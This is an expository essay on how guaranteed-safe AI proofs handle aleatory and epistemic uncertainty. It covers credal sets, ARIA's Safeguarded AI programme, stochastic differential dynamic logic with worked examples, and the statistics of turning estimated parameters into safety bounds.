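# Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in stochastic world models for guaranteed-safe AI

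## Two kinds of uncertainty and what guaranteed-safe AI proves

Aleatory uncertainty is uncertainty that a model treats as chance, such as the gusts that hit a drone when the model gives their distribution. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing the drone's mass or how the gusts are distributed. Engineers use the distinction in risk analysis, and it now matters in AI safety too. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name guaranteed-safe AI for a family of approaches that aim to give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee, ideally a proof that its chance of causing harm stays below a stated limit. Such a proof can only be about a mathematical model of the world, and that model contains some probabilities that its builders know well and others that they have estimated, argued over or guessed.

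Two coins show the difference. The first is fair, and about half of its hundred recorded tosses came up heads. The second has an unknown bias, and nobody has seen it tossed. Someone who must name one probability of heads for the next toss will probably say one half for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses these coins to separate the balance of evidence, which is even in both cases, from its weight, which is large for the first coin and zero for the second. Giving each coin a set of probabilities, {0.5} for the fair coin and [0, 1] for the other, preserves the difference in weight that a single number loses.

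The loss matters when someone has to guarantee something. Suppose ten heads in a row represents harm. For the fair coin, the probability is 1 in 1,024. For the other coin, someone who considers every bias equally likely gets 1 in 11, because coins that lean heavily towards heads contribute most of the total. Someone who assigns no distribution to the bias can say only that the probability is between 0 and 1. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, meaning epistemic uncertainty to which no one assigns a single probability distribution.

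Defenders of single probabilities reply that beliefs about the two coins respond differently to new evidence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses under the name of resiliency. Seeing one head barely changes the estimate for the well-tested coin, but it raises the estimate for the other from one half to two thirds if every bias was equally likely at the start. So a single distribution can record how much someone knows, provided that it covers the possible biases as well as the next toss. That seems right, but the figure of 1 in 11 then depends on the starting assumption about biases, which no toss has tested, and so does any safety proof that uses the figure.

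### Where the line between them falls

*Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009), the standard engineering discussion of the distinction, calls an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none. A coin toss is usually treated as pure chance, but someone who knew the coin's physical state as it left the hand could predict the result better than chance. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses this example to argue that the distinction is unambiguous only within a particular model.

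The same quantity can also involve both kinds of uncertainty. Wind load on a building is aleatory, but engineers estimate its long-term statistics from historical records. As Li points out in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, this means the probability model is itself imperfect knowledge. The same is usually true of a stochastic world model. For example, it may represent gusts with a distribution whose mean and variance were estimated from measurements on a finite number of days.

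Some fields keep the two apart anyway, though this takes considerable work. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, which set out a method for estimating earthquake hazard in the United States, requires analysts to treat them separately and to show users of the result the epistemic part in full. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty* estimates that much, perhaps most, of the work in such an analysis would go into handling uncertainty. Separating the two lets a reader see whether a hazard figure is high because earthquakes are frequent or because the experts disagree.

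Machine-learning researchers adopted these terms and have recently begun to doubt them. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), Bickford Smith and colleagues found that researchers use each word for several mathematical quantities that can differ. "Aleatoric", for instance, may mean the randomness in the process that generated the training data, the randomness in the evaluation data, or the uncertainty that would remain in the model's predictions after unlimited data. Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting from the decision at hand and the loss a bad decision brings, and measuring uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. This measure is variance when the loss is squared error and entropy when it is logarithmic.

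The definitions can even give opposite answers. Suppose a learner has narrowed a coin down to two candidates, one with two heads and one with two tails. According to ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, researchers who measure epistemic uncertainty by disagreement between the remaining models call it maximal, while those who measure it by the number of remaining models call it close to zero. The same essay reports an experiment by Mucsányi and colleagues, who tested twelve methods that split a model's uncertainty into two estimates. The two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 on every method, so in practice they measured nearly the same thing. Conversation complicates the split further, because a chatbot's uncertainty about what a user wants changes from irreducible to reducible when the chatbot thinks of a question to ask. Kirchhof,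 Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, conclude that the two-way split is too limited for language-model agents that deal with users.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) makes the criticism with the most direct consequences for safety proofs. Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. Young gives a counterexample with a hidden fair bit and two places to collect data. Labels at place 0 are fair coin flips independent of the bit, while labels at place 1 equal the bit. All the training data come from place 0, but the task is to predict the label at place 1. Even a million training points leave the uncertainty about that label at exactly one bit, whereas a single observation at place 1 would remove it. None of this uncertainty is aleatory, because anyone who knew the hidden bit would know the label.

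Young also considers a noisy version, in which the label at place 1 matches the bit nine times in ten. The epistemic part then stays at about 0.37 nats (a nat is a unit of information, roughly 1.44 bits) however much data comes from place 0, but ten observations at place 1 bring it below 0.01 nats. If a small fraction η of the ordinary data comes from place 1, the uncertainty falls substantially only after on the order of 1/η samples. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can reduce and a part that only data from a different source can reduce.

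A drone maker with a hundred thousand flight hours in light wind may still know little about how its drones behave in storms. The extra hours make every estimate for light wind more precise but may do little to improve the estimates for storms, so the size of the data set is not evidence that the epistemic uncertainty has gone.

Most of this criticism concerns estimators that try to extract separate aleatory and epistemic estimates from one trained network's predictions, so it applies less to formal proofs. Anyone who writes a formal world model has to declare which quantities have a distribution and which do not, and critics can inspect that declaration. The label still depends on the model, as Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen held. A harder problem is that the list of variables may be wrong. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls this ontological uncertainty and treats it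 as a separate category, since an analyst can learn a great deal about every quantity in a model without learning that another is missing.

### Nondeterminism and sets of probabilities

Formal methods have an older way of handling ignorance, called nondeterminism. A nondeterministic model allows several possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities, and a proof must cover them all. For example, if a door on a robot's route may be open or shut, a proof that the robot never hits the door has to work in both cases, however rarely anyone shuts it.

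A credal set is a convex set of probability distributions, any of which may be the true one. "Convex" means that the set also contains every weighted average of its members. The standard example is an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961: ninety marbles, of which thirty are red and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The credal set consists of all distributions that give red a probability of 1/3 and divide the remaining 2/3 between blue and yellow. (Strictly, only 61 mixtures of blue and yellow are possible; convexity fills in the gaps.)

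The lower and upper probabilities of an event are the smallest and largest probabilities that any distribution in the set assigns to it. For blue they are 0 and 2/3, and for red they are both 1/3. The upper probability of an event equals one minus the lower probability that it doesn't happen, so an upper bound on the probability of harm is equivalent to a lower bound on the probability of safety.

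An interval for each event carries less information than the set does. Someone who has only the intervals for blue and yellow, each from 0 to 2/3, would add the two upper bounds and conclude that "blue or yellow" might be certain. In the set, its probability is exactly 2/3, because more blue means less yellow. Tools that store intervals can therefore produce bounds that are correct but looser than necessary.

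Convexity has a different drawback, which is that averaging distributions can destroy independence. A worst-case bound on a single event is unaffected, because averaging can never push the event's probability above the largest value already in the set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case with two experts who agree that two events are independent. One expert gives each event a probability of 1/3, and the other gives each 2/3. In the equal average of their distributions, each event has probability 1/2, but the probability of both together is 5/18 instead of 1/4, so the events are no longer independent.

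A low failure rate often depends on components failing independently. Dalrymple and colleagues mention fault trees, in which two redundant components that each fail at a rate of at most 1/n fail together at a rate of at most 1/n², if their failures are independent. If n is 1,000, that bound is one in a million. Without any knowledge of how the failures are related, the bound is the smaller of the two individual bounds, which is one in a thousand. So even when the distribution of each component is known exactly, the joint distribution can still be uncertain by a factor of a thousand.

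### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues start from the limits of testing. If an autonomous car drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles under the same conditions. But human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them, and then the estimate no longer holds. Testers can also miss failures. Dalrymple and colleagues instead propose using a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which checks the system against the specification within the world model. The system can remain a black box as long as the verifier can establish the effects of its outputs.

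They define the framework twice. In the body of the paper the guarantee may rest on a single world model, a set of them or a probability distribution over them, and the model should cover every future effect that bears on the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible. Appendix B of the July 2024 version gives a formal definition. It begins with a set A of actions, a set S of world states and a set O of observations. Write Δ(X) for all the probability distributions on a set X, and P(X) for all the subsets of X. Then:

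- A policy π, which stands for the AI system, maps each history of observations and actions to a distribution over the next action. In symbols, π: (O × A)* × O → Δ(A).
- A world model m maps each state and action to a set of probability distributions over the next observation and state. In symbols, m: S × A → P(Δ(O × S)).
- A safety specification ψ gives each pair of a policy and a world model a number between 0 and 1.
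- A verifier V is an algorithm that computes or estimates this number. Its output is a set of values, so it may return an interval.

A guaranteed-safe AI system combines all four, and the verifier's output for that policy and model falls inside a permissible set.

The second item matters here. An ordinary probabilistic model returns one distribution for each state and action, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that their definition includes this as a special case in which the set has a single member. The definition also includes models that return a credal set. For a delivery robot at a blind corner, a precise model might give a collision probability of 0.01 for the action "proceed", while a cautious one might give every value from 0.005 to 0.03. If the specification limits the worst-case collision probability to 0.02, the same robot at the same corner passes under the precise model and fails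 under the cautious one.

The formal definition leaves open how a set of distributions turns into the single number that the specification returns. Taking the largest probability of harm is the natural choice for a safety guarantee, but the author of the specification has to make that choice. The definition also doesn't specify whether the distribution may change from one step to the next. Suppose a coin's probability of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6. If that probability is unknown but fixed, the chance that two tosses come out differently is at most 0.5. If it may be 0.6 on the first toss and 0.4 on the second, the chance can reach 0.52. A drone's mass is like the fixed probability, while the wind is more like the changing one. A modeller can keep an unknown quantity fixed across steps by putting it into the state S, but has to remember to do so.

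Human behaviour is the hardest part of a world model to write down. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of it that is both highly accurate and open to inspection, and they remark that an accurate one would itself be a general AI. They suggest using nondeterminism instead. The world model specifies a class of possible behaviours for each person, some of which may involve chance, and the verifier must establish safety for every combination of these behaviours. For the autonomous car, the class could include drivers who cut in more sharply than any driver in the test data, and no one would need to estimate how common such drivers are.

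That removes one estimate but still leaves a judgement about how wide the class should be. If the class includes pedestrians who leap in front of a moving car without warning, probably no car moving at a useful speed can pass. If it excludes them, the theorem does not cover what happens when a pedestrian does this. The choice of class is an empirical claim about how people behave, and the proof provides no evidence for it.

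Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world is too complicated to model well enough. Part of their answer is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If a verifier proves a policy safe over n steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, they calculate that one should believe the policy is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37% if ε is one in a thousand, and 99.9% if ε is one in a million. The bound therefore depends heavily on ε, an epistemic probability that someone has to supply from outside the proof.

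They also answer that every strategy for safe AI rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model merely makes them explicit. This is a fair point against critics who prefer testing, since testers also make assumptions and often leave them unstated. It is less helpful to someone deciding whether to rely on a particular bound, because explicit assumptions are easier to check but still have to be checked.

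### What ARIA asks of a modelling language

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, has tried to get tools of this kind built. In April 2024 its programme Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple designed and first directed, opened a call for mathematical languages in which people and AI systems could write world models, specifications and proofs, with up to £3.5 million for the first year. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the text of the call, states that probability alone "lacks sufficient epistemological humility". It asks for descriptions that define classes of probabilistic models, an idea it credits to the computer scientist Jeannette Wing. A system counts as correct if the probability of harmful outcomes stays within a socially agreed limit for every model in the class.

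The languages should be able to combine chance, nondeterminism and partiality (a model may leave some outcomes undefined). ARIA calls credal sets an "elegant baseline" for combining chance and nondeterminism. The languages should ideally represent many kinds of systems, including Markov decision processes (models in which an agent's action fixes the odds of the next state), stochastic differential equations, which describe continuous motion under random disturbance, and stochastic hybrid systems, which mix such motion with discrete jumps. ARIA also asks for checkable certificates of linear inequalities between probabilities at different times, which would cover a statement such as "the chance of a collision within ten minutes is at most one in a million".

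The programme has since changed course, though mostly for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple said that frontier models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon acquire by default many of the skills that the programme had meant to train into specialised systems. ARIA dropped that strand and widened the toolkit. Nora Ammann, who later became director, writes in the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that ARIA moved £18 million into tooling. Ammann says the programme also changed because international agreement to release powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers" had become less likely. ARIA also cancelled a planned funding round for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the £59 million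 programme now puts £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects.

The requirement on uncertainty remained through these changes. Ammann wants a common foundation for modelling languages that can host both Bayesian uncertainty, where a probability distribution expresses what someone does not know, and Knightian uncertainty, where no single distribution does. The thesis describes formal methods as widening in scope from deterministic to probabilistic to imprecise probabilistic models. It gives, as an example specification, an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. The applications may not test this requirement much, because many proofs about software correctness need no probabilities. A programme that concentrates on secure code can therefore succeed without testing whether its treatment of imprecise probability works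 for a drone in the wind or an electricity grid.

Logics for proving probability bounds about physical systems already exist. Stochastic differential dynamic logic, which André Platzer published in 2011, covers programs that contain stochastic differential equations and assumes that every distribution in the program is known. In the terms of Appendix B, this is the special case of a set with one member. ARIA asks for bounds that hold across a whole class of models, which will usually have infinitely many members because a mass, a failure rate or the shape of a distribution is unknown. Can a logic that assumes known distributions be used for such world models?

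## Stochastic differential dynamic logic, where every probability is given

Stochastic differential dynamic logic (SdL) can handle world models in which some numbers are unknown, but the modeller must state the distribution behind every random step. Platzer's *Stochastic Differential Dynamic Logic for Stochastic Hybrid Programs* (2011) introduced it as the first logic for verifying stochastic hybrid systems. SdL extends Platzer's earlier differential dynamic logic (dL), which covers computation and continuous motion without chance. A typical SdL theorem puts an upper bound on the probability that a system ever reaches a bad state, which is the kind of statement guaranteed-safe AI needs.

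### Drift, diffusion and Brownian motion

A stochastic differential equation describes a quantity that changes continuously and partly at random. *Brownian motion in Isabelle/HOL* (Pardillo Laursen, Foster and Post, 2024) gives the example of a room with a thermostat. While the heating is off, the temperature T follows the equation dT = −0.1T dt + 0.1 dB. The first term is the drift, the rate at which the temperature would change without noise. At 20 degrees it is −2 degrees per unit of time. The 0.1 in the second term is the diffusion coefficient, which sets the strength of the noise. Turning the heating on changes the drift to 5 − 0.1T, or +3 at 20 degrees, but does not change the noise.

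The noise B is Brownian motion, which is like a random walk with very small, frequent steps. It starts at zero and moves continuously. Its change over any period follows a bell curve with mean zero and variance equal to the length of the period, and changes over separate periods are independent. The typical size of the noise therefore grows with the square root of time. On its own, the term 0.1 dB produces a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees over one unit of time and 0.2 degrees over four.

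These are strong assumptions. Wind that blows from the west for an hour is not independent from one minute to the next, and opening a window can cool a room by more than is plausible under a bell curve. A modeller can represent these effects with extra variables, but then has to supply probabilities for those too.

### Where an SdL program gets its probabilities

SdL describes a system as a program built from seven kinds of instruction. In the table, α and β are programs, H is a condition, and θ, b and σ are made up of polynomials with rational coefficients in the program's variables.

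| Instruction | Effect | Source of probability |
|---|---|---|
| x := θ | Sets x to the value of θ | None |
| x := ∗ | Sets x to a random value | A stated distribution, such as uniform between 0 and 1 |
| ?H | Continues only if H holds | None |
| dx = b dt + σ dW & H | Lets x move with drift b and diffusion σ until it leaves the region H | Brownian motion W |
| λα ⊕ νβ | Runs α with probability λ and β with probability ν | Two rational numbers that add up to 1 |
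| α; β | Runs α, then β | None |
| α∗ | Repeats α | None |

Platzer fixes a single probability measure, which gives each event one probability. Each random assignment and each choice uses its own random number, each differential equation uses its own Brownian motion, and all of these are independent of one another.

A modeller who gives each of two redundant components its own random choice assumes that their failures are independent, which is easy to overlook. The one-in-a-million figure in the previous section rests on the same assumption. A modeller who thinks the failures have a common cause can draw one random number and use it for both components, but that also assumes one particular form of dependence.

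Platzer points out that a car with a low average crash rate over its lifetime is still unsafe if it has a high chance of crashing on its first ride. SdL therefore bounds the probability that something goes wrong at any moment of a run. It takes the worst case over time and averages over random outcomes, but it does not take a worst case over different probability measures.

When a run fails a test, Platzer's convention gives it the value zero, so a statement about harm counts the run as harmless. This can mislead, as in the 2011 shorthand for an if-statement, which gives each branch a weight of one half and puts a test in front of it. If the condition holds, half of the probability goes to the other branch, where the test fails. The calculated probability of harm is then half of what it should be, even if the model of the physical world is correct. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (Platzer,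 2012), a survey of the whole family of logics, drops the one-half weights.

### Why Platzer prefers probability to the worst case

A nondeterministic model needs no distributions, but Platzer objects that it can be too pessimistic to be useful, because it always allows the environment's worst behavior. The 2012 survey gives the example of a channel that sometimes loses messages. In a nondeterministic model, each message may arrive or disappear, so the proof must cover the case where all of them disappear. Platzer calls this case possible but extremely unlikely, unless there is an adversary.

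The difference can be very large. If the channel loses each message independently with probability 0.1, the chance of ten losses in a row is one in ten billion, while the nondeterministic model shows only that this is possible. The argument is stronger still for Brownian noise, which follows a bell curve and so has no maximum size. A worst-case analysis would have to let the noise carry a drone any distance in any time, however short, so no controller could pass.

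Platzer recommends probabilities when the nondeterministic view is too imprecise or "whenever we have good stochastic models". The second condition is the difficult one for guaranteed-safe AI. If interference blocks the channel for several seconds at a time, ten losses in a row may be almost as likely as one, and the figure of one in ten billion is worthless. Someone who lacks a good model can still do better than assume that anything can happen. If the losses are independent and the loss rate is only known to lie between 0.05 and 0.2, the chance of ten losses in a row is still at most about one in ten million. That calculation uses a set of probabilities, which is less information than SdL requires but much more than a nondeterministic model contains.

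### The rotating particle

The 2011 paper ends its account of the proof rules with a small example. A particle moves in a plane with coordinates x and y. The program first tests that x² + y² is at most 1/3, then halves x, and then lets the particle follow the equations

dx = −x/2 dt − y dW

dy = −y/2 dt + x dW

for as long as x² + y² stays below 10. The theorem is that x² + y² reaches 1 with a probability of at most 1/3. Platzer's technical report of the same title (2011) first proves a version without the halving, which is the one used below.

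The quantity x² + y² is the squared distance from the origin. The noise pushes the particle at right angles to the line joining it to the origin. A straight step in that direction always ends slightly farther from the origin, so the noise tends to increase the distance. The drift pulls the particle inwards at exactly the rate needed to compensate.

To use SdL's rule for stochastic differential equations, one picks a smooth function f of the state that measures danger, a threshold λ and a bound p. If the region is bounded, the rule has three premises:

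- When the motion starts, f is at most λ times p.
- Inside the region, f is never negative.
- Inside the region, the expected rate of change of f is never positive.

The probability that f ever reaches λ is therefore at most p. The same reasoning applies to a gambler who starts with £1, cannot go into debt and plays only games that are fair or worse. The chance that this gambler ever holds £3 is at most one in three, since otherwise the expected winnings would be positive.

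For the particle, take f = x² + y², λ = 1 and p = 1/3. The opening test guarantees the first premise, and a sum of squares is never negative. The third premise needs a calculation, which is more informative if the noise has an adjustable strength s. Multiplying both diffusion terms by s gives

dx = −x/2 dt − s y dW

dy = −y/2 dt + s x dW

and Platzer's example is the case s = 1. The ordinary rule for differentiating a square needs a correction for Brownian noise, which comes from Itô's formula: the squared noise term (dW)² counts as dt. So

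d(x²) = −x² dt − 2s xy dW + s²y² dt

d(y²) = −y² dt + 2s xy dW + s²x² dt

and in the sum the two noise terms cancel, which leaves

d(x² + y²) = (s² − 1)(x² + y²) dt.

At s = 1 the right-hand side is zero, so the third premise holds and the theorem follows. The calculation also shows that the true probability is 0, because the particle stays at its starting distance forever and only its direction is random. The proved bound of 1/3 is correct but very loose.

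The gap between 0 and 1/3 gives no margin of safety against an error in s. The premise holds for any s up to 1, because the distance stays the same or shrinks, but for any s above 1 the squared distance grows exponentially. At s = 1.01 it grows at a rate of 0.0201, so a particle that starts at x² + y² = 1/3 is certain to reach 1 after ln 3 / 0.0201, or about 55 units of time. At s = 1.001 it takes about 549 units, and at s = 1.1 about 5. Halving x at the start, as in the original program, delays this for most starting points but doesn't prevent it.

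A one per cent error in the strength of the noise therefore changes the true probability from 0 to 1, although the theorem about s = 1 remains valid. Few engineers know the strength of a random disturbance that precisely. The example is extreme because the inward and outward effects balance exactly at s = 1, and a system with a strong inward pull would tolerate larger errors. A reader cannot tell from the bound alone which kind of system it describes, and has to check how much slack the third premise has.

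### How much ignorance the proof rule can hold

One remedy for the problem in the calculation above is to prove the premise for every value of s that might be the true one. This is routine in dL. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) explains that a dL formula is valid only if it is true in all states and under all interpretations of its function symbols, so a proof with an unspecified constant covers all of its values. The grammar of SdL has no function symbols, but a modeller can make s a variable that no instruction changes. A valid SdL statement must hold for every starting state, so it holds for every starting value of s that passes a test such as ?(0 ≤ s ≤ 1).

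This conflicts with a technical condition in the 2011 paper, which requires the drift and diffusion coefficients to be globally Lipschitz, meaning the difference between their values at two states is never more than a fixed multiple of the distance between the states. Without such a condition, a solution can diverge to infinity in finite time. The coefficient s·y satisfies the condition if s is a number such as 0.9, but not if s is a variable, because the slope in y is then s, which has no upper limit across all states.

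The failure is largely formal, since s never changes during a run and the equation is well behaved for each value of s. Platzer's survey requires only local Lipschitz continuity, which every polynomial has. Roberts, Kopylov and Nogin (2021), in *Semantics and Axiomatization for Stochastic Differential Dynamic Logic*, require the condition only within the region H, and a modeller can include the limits on s in H. Someone who follows the 2011 wording strictly can still prove the theorem for any particular rational s, but not for all rational s in one statement.

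The third premise then becomes the claim that (s² − 1)(x² + y²) ≤ 0 for all x and y in the region and all s from 0 to 1. This is a statement about polynomial inequalities over the real numbers, and Alfred Tarski's algorithm can decide every such statement. The resulting bound is robust, meaning it holds for every model in a stated set. An engineer who has measured s still needs to know that it is at most 1, and a confidence interval that extends above 1 doesn't establish this.

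The same check covers more than an unknown constant. The third premise is about the expected change in f at each moment, and the proof never uses the fact that s has the same value from one moment to the next. If the premise holds for every s in the interval, then s can also vary during the run, as long as it doesn't depend on future noise. This matters for a quantity like the strength of the wind, which nobody expects to stay constant. The argument takes place outside the logic, however, because SdL has no instruction that lets a coefficient wander within limits. (Mathematicians have developed a theory of Brownian motion whose volatility is uncertain in this way.)

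Covering a varying s may be harder in other examples, because a single function f has to work for the whole interval. When s is an unknown constant, f can depend on s and so measure danger differently for each value. But when s varies, such an f changes whenever s does, so the gambling argument no longer applies directly.

The proof also works for values of s slightly above 1 if the run has a time limit. Suppose s may be as large as 1.01 but only the first ten units of time matter. One can add a clock t to the program, require t < 10 in the region, and use f = (x² + y²)(1.26 − 0.026t). The second factor falls from 1.26 to 1, fast enough to offset the growth in x² + y², so the third premise holds for all s up to 1.01. At the start f is at most 0.42, and f is at least 1 whenever x² + y² is. The probability that x² + y² reaches 1 within ten units of time is therefore at most 0.42. Without the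 time limit, no bound below 1 would hold for this range of s, because x² + y² is certain to reach 1 when s = 1.01.

Representing an unknown s as a random draw gives a very different result. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) explains that in dL, the instruction x := ∗ assigns an arbitrary value, and a test after it limits the range. SdL uses the same symbols for a draw from a stated distribution. Suppose a modeller knows only that s is between 0.9 and 1.01, and writes a program that draws it uniformly from that interval. About 9% of draws are above 1, so the probability of ever reaching x² + y² = 1 from a start at 1/3 is about 9%, and the bound of 1/3 holds again. But if the real s is 1.005, the particle is certain to get there. The uniform distribution is a claim about how often each value of s occurs, and the modeller has no evidence for it.

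So SdL can represent a good deal of epistemic uncertainty, provided that it concerns numbers inside equations whose form is known. It can also represent an unknown choice weight q. The grammar allows only rational constants as weights, but the program can draw a uniform random number u and test whether it is below a variable q. The starting state doesn't need a distribution, since the bound has to hold for every start that passes the opening test. The shape of each distribution and the independence of each draw remain fixed.

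### Related languages and their treatment of chance

Other languages for systems of this kind take mostly the same approach. In *Extending Hybrid CSP with Probability and Stochasticity*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2015) start from a language for processes that exchange messages and replace its nondeterministic choice with a probabilistic one, in which the modeller states the probability p of taking the first option. The modeller also supplies weights that determine the odds of each message going first when several are ready at the same moment. Their main example is an aircraft that steers back towards its path at an angle of 45 degrees whenever wind or cloud pushes it away. The disturbance is Brownian motion with no coefficient in front of it, which fixes the wind's strength at 1. The equation has no drift term for a steady crosswind.

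*An Adequate While-Language for Stochastic Hybrid Computation* (Neves, Proença and Souza, 2025) presents a language with fewer instructions. It uses ordinary differential equations, without noise, and all randomness comes from drawing numbers uniformly between 0 and 1. Programs convert these numbers by formula into samples from exponential, normal or other distributions. The language has no nondeterministic choice.

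In one of their examples, a car follows another that is initially 50 metres ahead, and its controller chooses each second whether to accelerate or brake. If the leader's acceleration is random but always between −1 and 1 m/s², the follower can be kept completely safe by designing the controller for a leader that brakes as hard as possible, though the follower then stays farther behind. This works for any distribution on that range, so nobody needs to know the right one. If instead the time between decisions is random and has no upper limit, there is no worst case to plan for. Neves and colleagues simulated this version 50 times and found that collisions were improbable but did happen. Such a simulation is useful for exploring a model but far from a guarantee, because 50 runs would miss a failure that occurs in 1% of runs about 60% of the time.

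Guaranteed-safe AI requires machine-checked proofs, and progress on these has been slower. Researchers still propose new logics, such as *A Hoare Logic for Continuous-Time Stochastic Processes* (2026). But in October 2024 Pardillo Laursen and colleagues knew of no implementation of SdL or of stochastic hybrid CSP, the language of Peng and colleagues. As a first step towards an implementation, they constructed Brownian motion in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. This took about 7,000 lines of proof for material that fills about 20 textbook pages.

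Machine checking would be useful in practice here, because the foundations of SdL appear to contain an error. Platzer has to show that every expression in the logic has a well-defined probability, but uses only rational times in the proof, assuming that these are enough. Roberts and colleagues give a counterexample in which x grows from 0 at a rate of 1 and the question is whether x² ever equals 2. This happens only at time √2, which is irrational, so a check of rational times misses it. The rotating particle is not affected, because x² + y² changes continuously, and if it crosses a threshold, it is also past that threshold at some rational time. Roberts and colleagues repair the general case by letting programs stop only at times from a list chosen in advance, and by counting a statement as valid if some such list works.

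Their version also adds nondeterministic choice, which could represent an unknown quantity, but the choice happens separately for each random outcome, as if whoever makes it could see all the noise in advance. For the coin in the previous section, whose probability of heads q lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the chance that two tosses come out differently was at most 0.5 if q was fixed and 0.52 if q could change between tosses. A program could instead pick q nondeterministically and then simulate each toss by checking whether a uniform random number between 0 and 1 is below q. Some permitted q makes the tosses differ unless both random numbers are below 0.4 or both are at least 0.6, and each of those cases has a probability of 0.16. The logic therefore gives 0.68, which is a safe upper bound but considerably higher than the true worst case.

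A modeller can avoid the problem by using uninterpreted symbols, which the 2021 version has, as dL does. A valid statement must be true under every interpretation of these symbols. If q is one of them, the logic fixes q before computing the probability, which gives the correct bound of 0.5. Treating s the same way also removes the Lipschitz difficulty with s·y, because s is then a plain number under each interpretation.

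Open function symbols even let one state a claim about all distributions of a gust, because if u is a uniform random number and f an unspecified function, f(u) can have any distribution. Proving the claim is much harder, because the axiom for random draws needs the value of an integral that depends on f, and Roberts and colleagues note that their language does not include integrals. The noise in the differential equations is still Brownian, whatever the symbols mean.

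None of these four languages has an instruction for drawing a value from an unspecified member of a set of distributions, an operator for the largest probability that the set gives to an event, or proof rules for working with such a set directly. A modeller can describe gusts as m + w·u, with u uniform, and prove a bound for all m and w within stated limits. But if the evidence gives only the gusts' average and variance, no choice of m and w represents it, because many non-uniform distributions have the same average and variance.

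## What a proof means when its parameters are estimated from data

Even when a model has the right form, most of its numbers are estimates based on measurements. Working out how safe a real drone is therefore requires both mathematics and statistics, and it involves three statements that are easy to confuse. The symbol θ denotes the model's unknown parameters.

- **The theorem:** if the parameters are θ, the chance of harm is at most p(θ).
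- **The statistical claim:** a set computed from the data contains the true θ with confidence 1 − β.
- **The claim about the world:** the chance that this system causes harm is at most some stated number.

A proof checker can verify the theorem completely. The statistical claim depends on how the data were collected and on assumptions such as independent measurements. People want the claim about the world, which depends on the theorem, the statistical claim, and a model of the right form.

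### A hovering drone

Suppose a drone is meant to hover in one place while gusts push it back and forth along a line. Its position x, in metres from the target, follows the equation dx = σ dW, where W is Brownian motion and time is in minutes. The equation has no drift term, so on average the gusts push equally in both directions. The variance of the position grows by σ² each minute, so σ² is called the variance rate. We want to know the probability that the drone strays a distance a from the target at least once within a time T.

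Platzer's proof rule for stochastic differential equations needs a function f that measures danger. One such function is f = x² + σ²(T − t), where t is the elapsed time. On average x² grows at the rate σ², and the other term shrinks at the same rate, so the expected change in f is zero. At the start f equals σ²T, and whenever the drone is at least a from x = 0, f is at least a². The chance of straying that far by time T is therefore at most σ²T/a². With σ² = 0.01 and a = T = 1, the bound is 0.010.

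Now suppose 0.01 is an estimate, the mean square of twenty one-minute displacements. If the model is right, the sum of the squares divided by σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with 20 degrees of freedom, which falls below 10.85 only 5% of the time. The sum here is 0.2, so the 95% upper confidence limit on σ² is 0.2/10.85, or 0.0184. The theorem holds for every σ², and its bound is proportional to σ², so the robust bound is also 0.0184. Using 0.01 instead would be a mistake, because an estimate from twenty displacements is below the true value in about 54% of data sets. With the same mean square, the upper limit would be 0.0119 for 200 displacements and 0.0105 for 2,000.

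The bound of 0.010 is very loose because it uses only the variance. For true Brownian motion with σ² = 0.01, the chance of straying a metre within a minute is about 3 in 10²³. At σ² = 0.0184, the chance is about 3.5 in 10¹³, ten billion times higher. Very small probabilities usually come from the tail of a distribution, where a modest error in a parameter has a huge effect. A tiny bound computed from a point estimate is therefore especially suspect.

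### What more data can settle

If a steady breeze is also blowing, the model needs a drift term, and drift is harder to estimate than the strength of the noise. After S minutes of observation, the best estimate of the drift is the total displacement divided by S. Its standard error is σ/√S, and recording the position more often doesn't reduce it, because the estimate uses only the start and end positions. The relative standard error of σ² estimated from n displacements is √(2/n), which an engineer can reduce by sampling faster.

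With σ = 0.1, estimating σ² to within about 1% takes 20,000 readings, which a sensor taking 100 readings a second collects in under four minutes. In practice, sampling faster stops helping once sensor error or the drone's inertia becomes important. Estimating the drift to within a millimetre per minute takes 10,000 minutes, or about a week, during which the wind will probably change. An undetected drift has little effect on a flight much shorter than the observation period, but on a much longer flight it can move the drone farther than the noise does.

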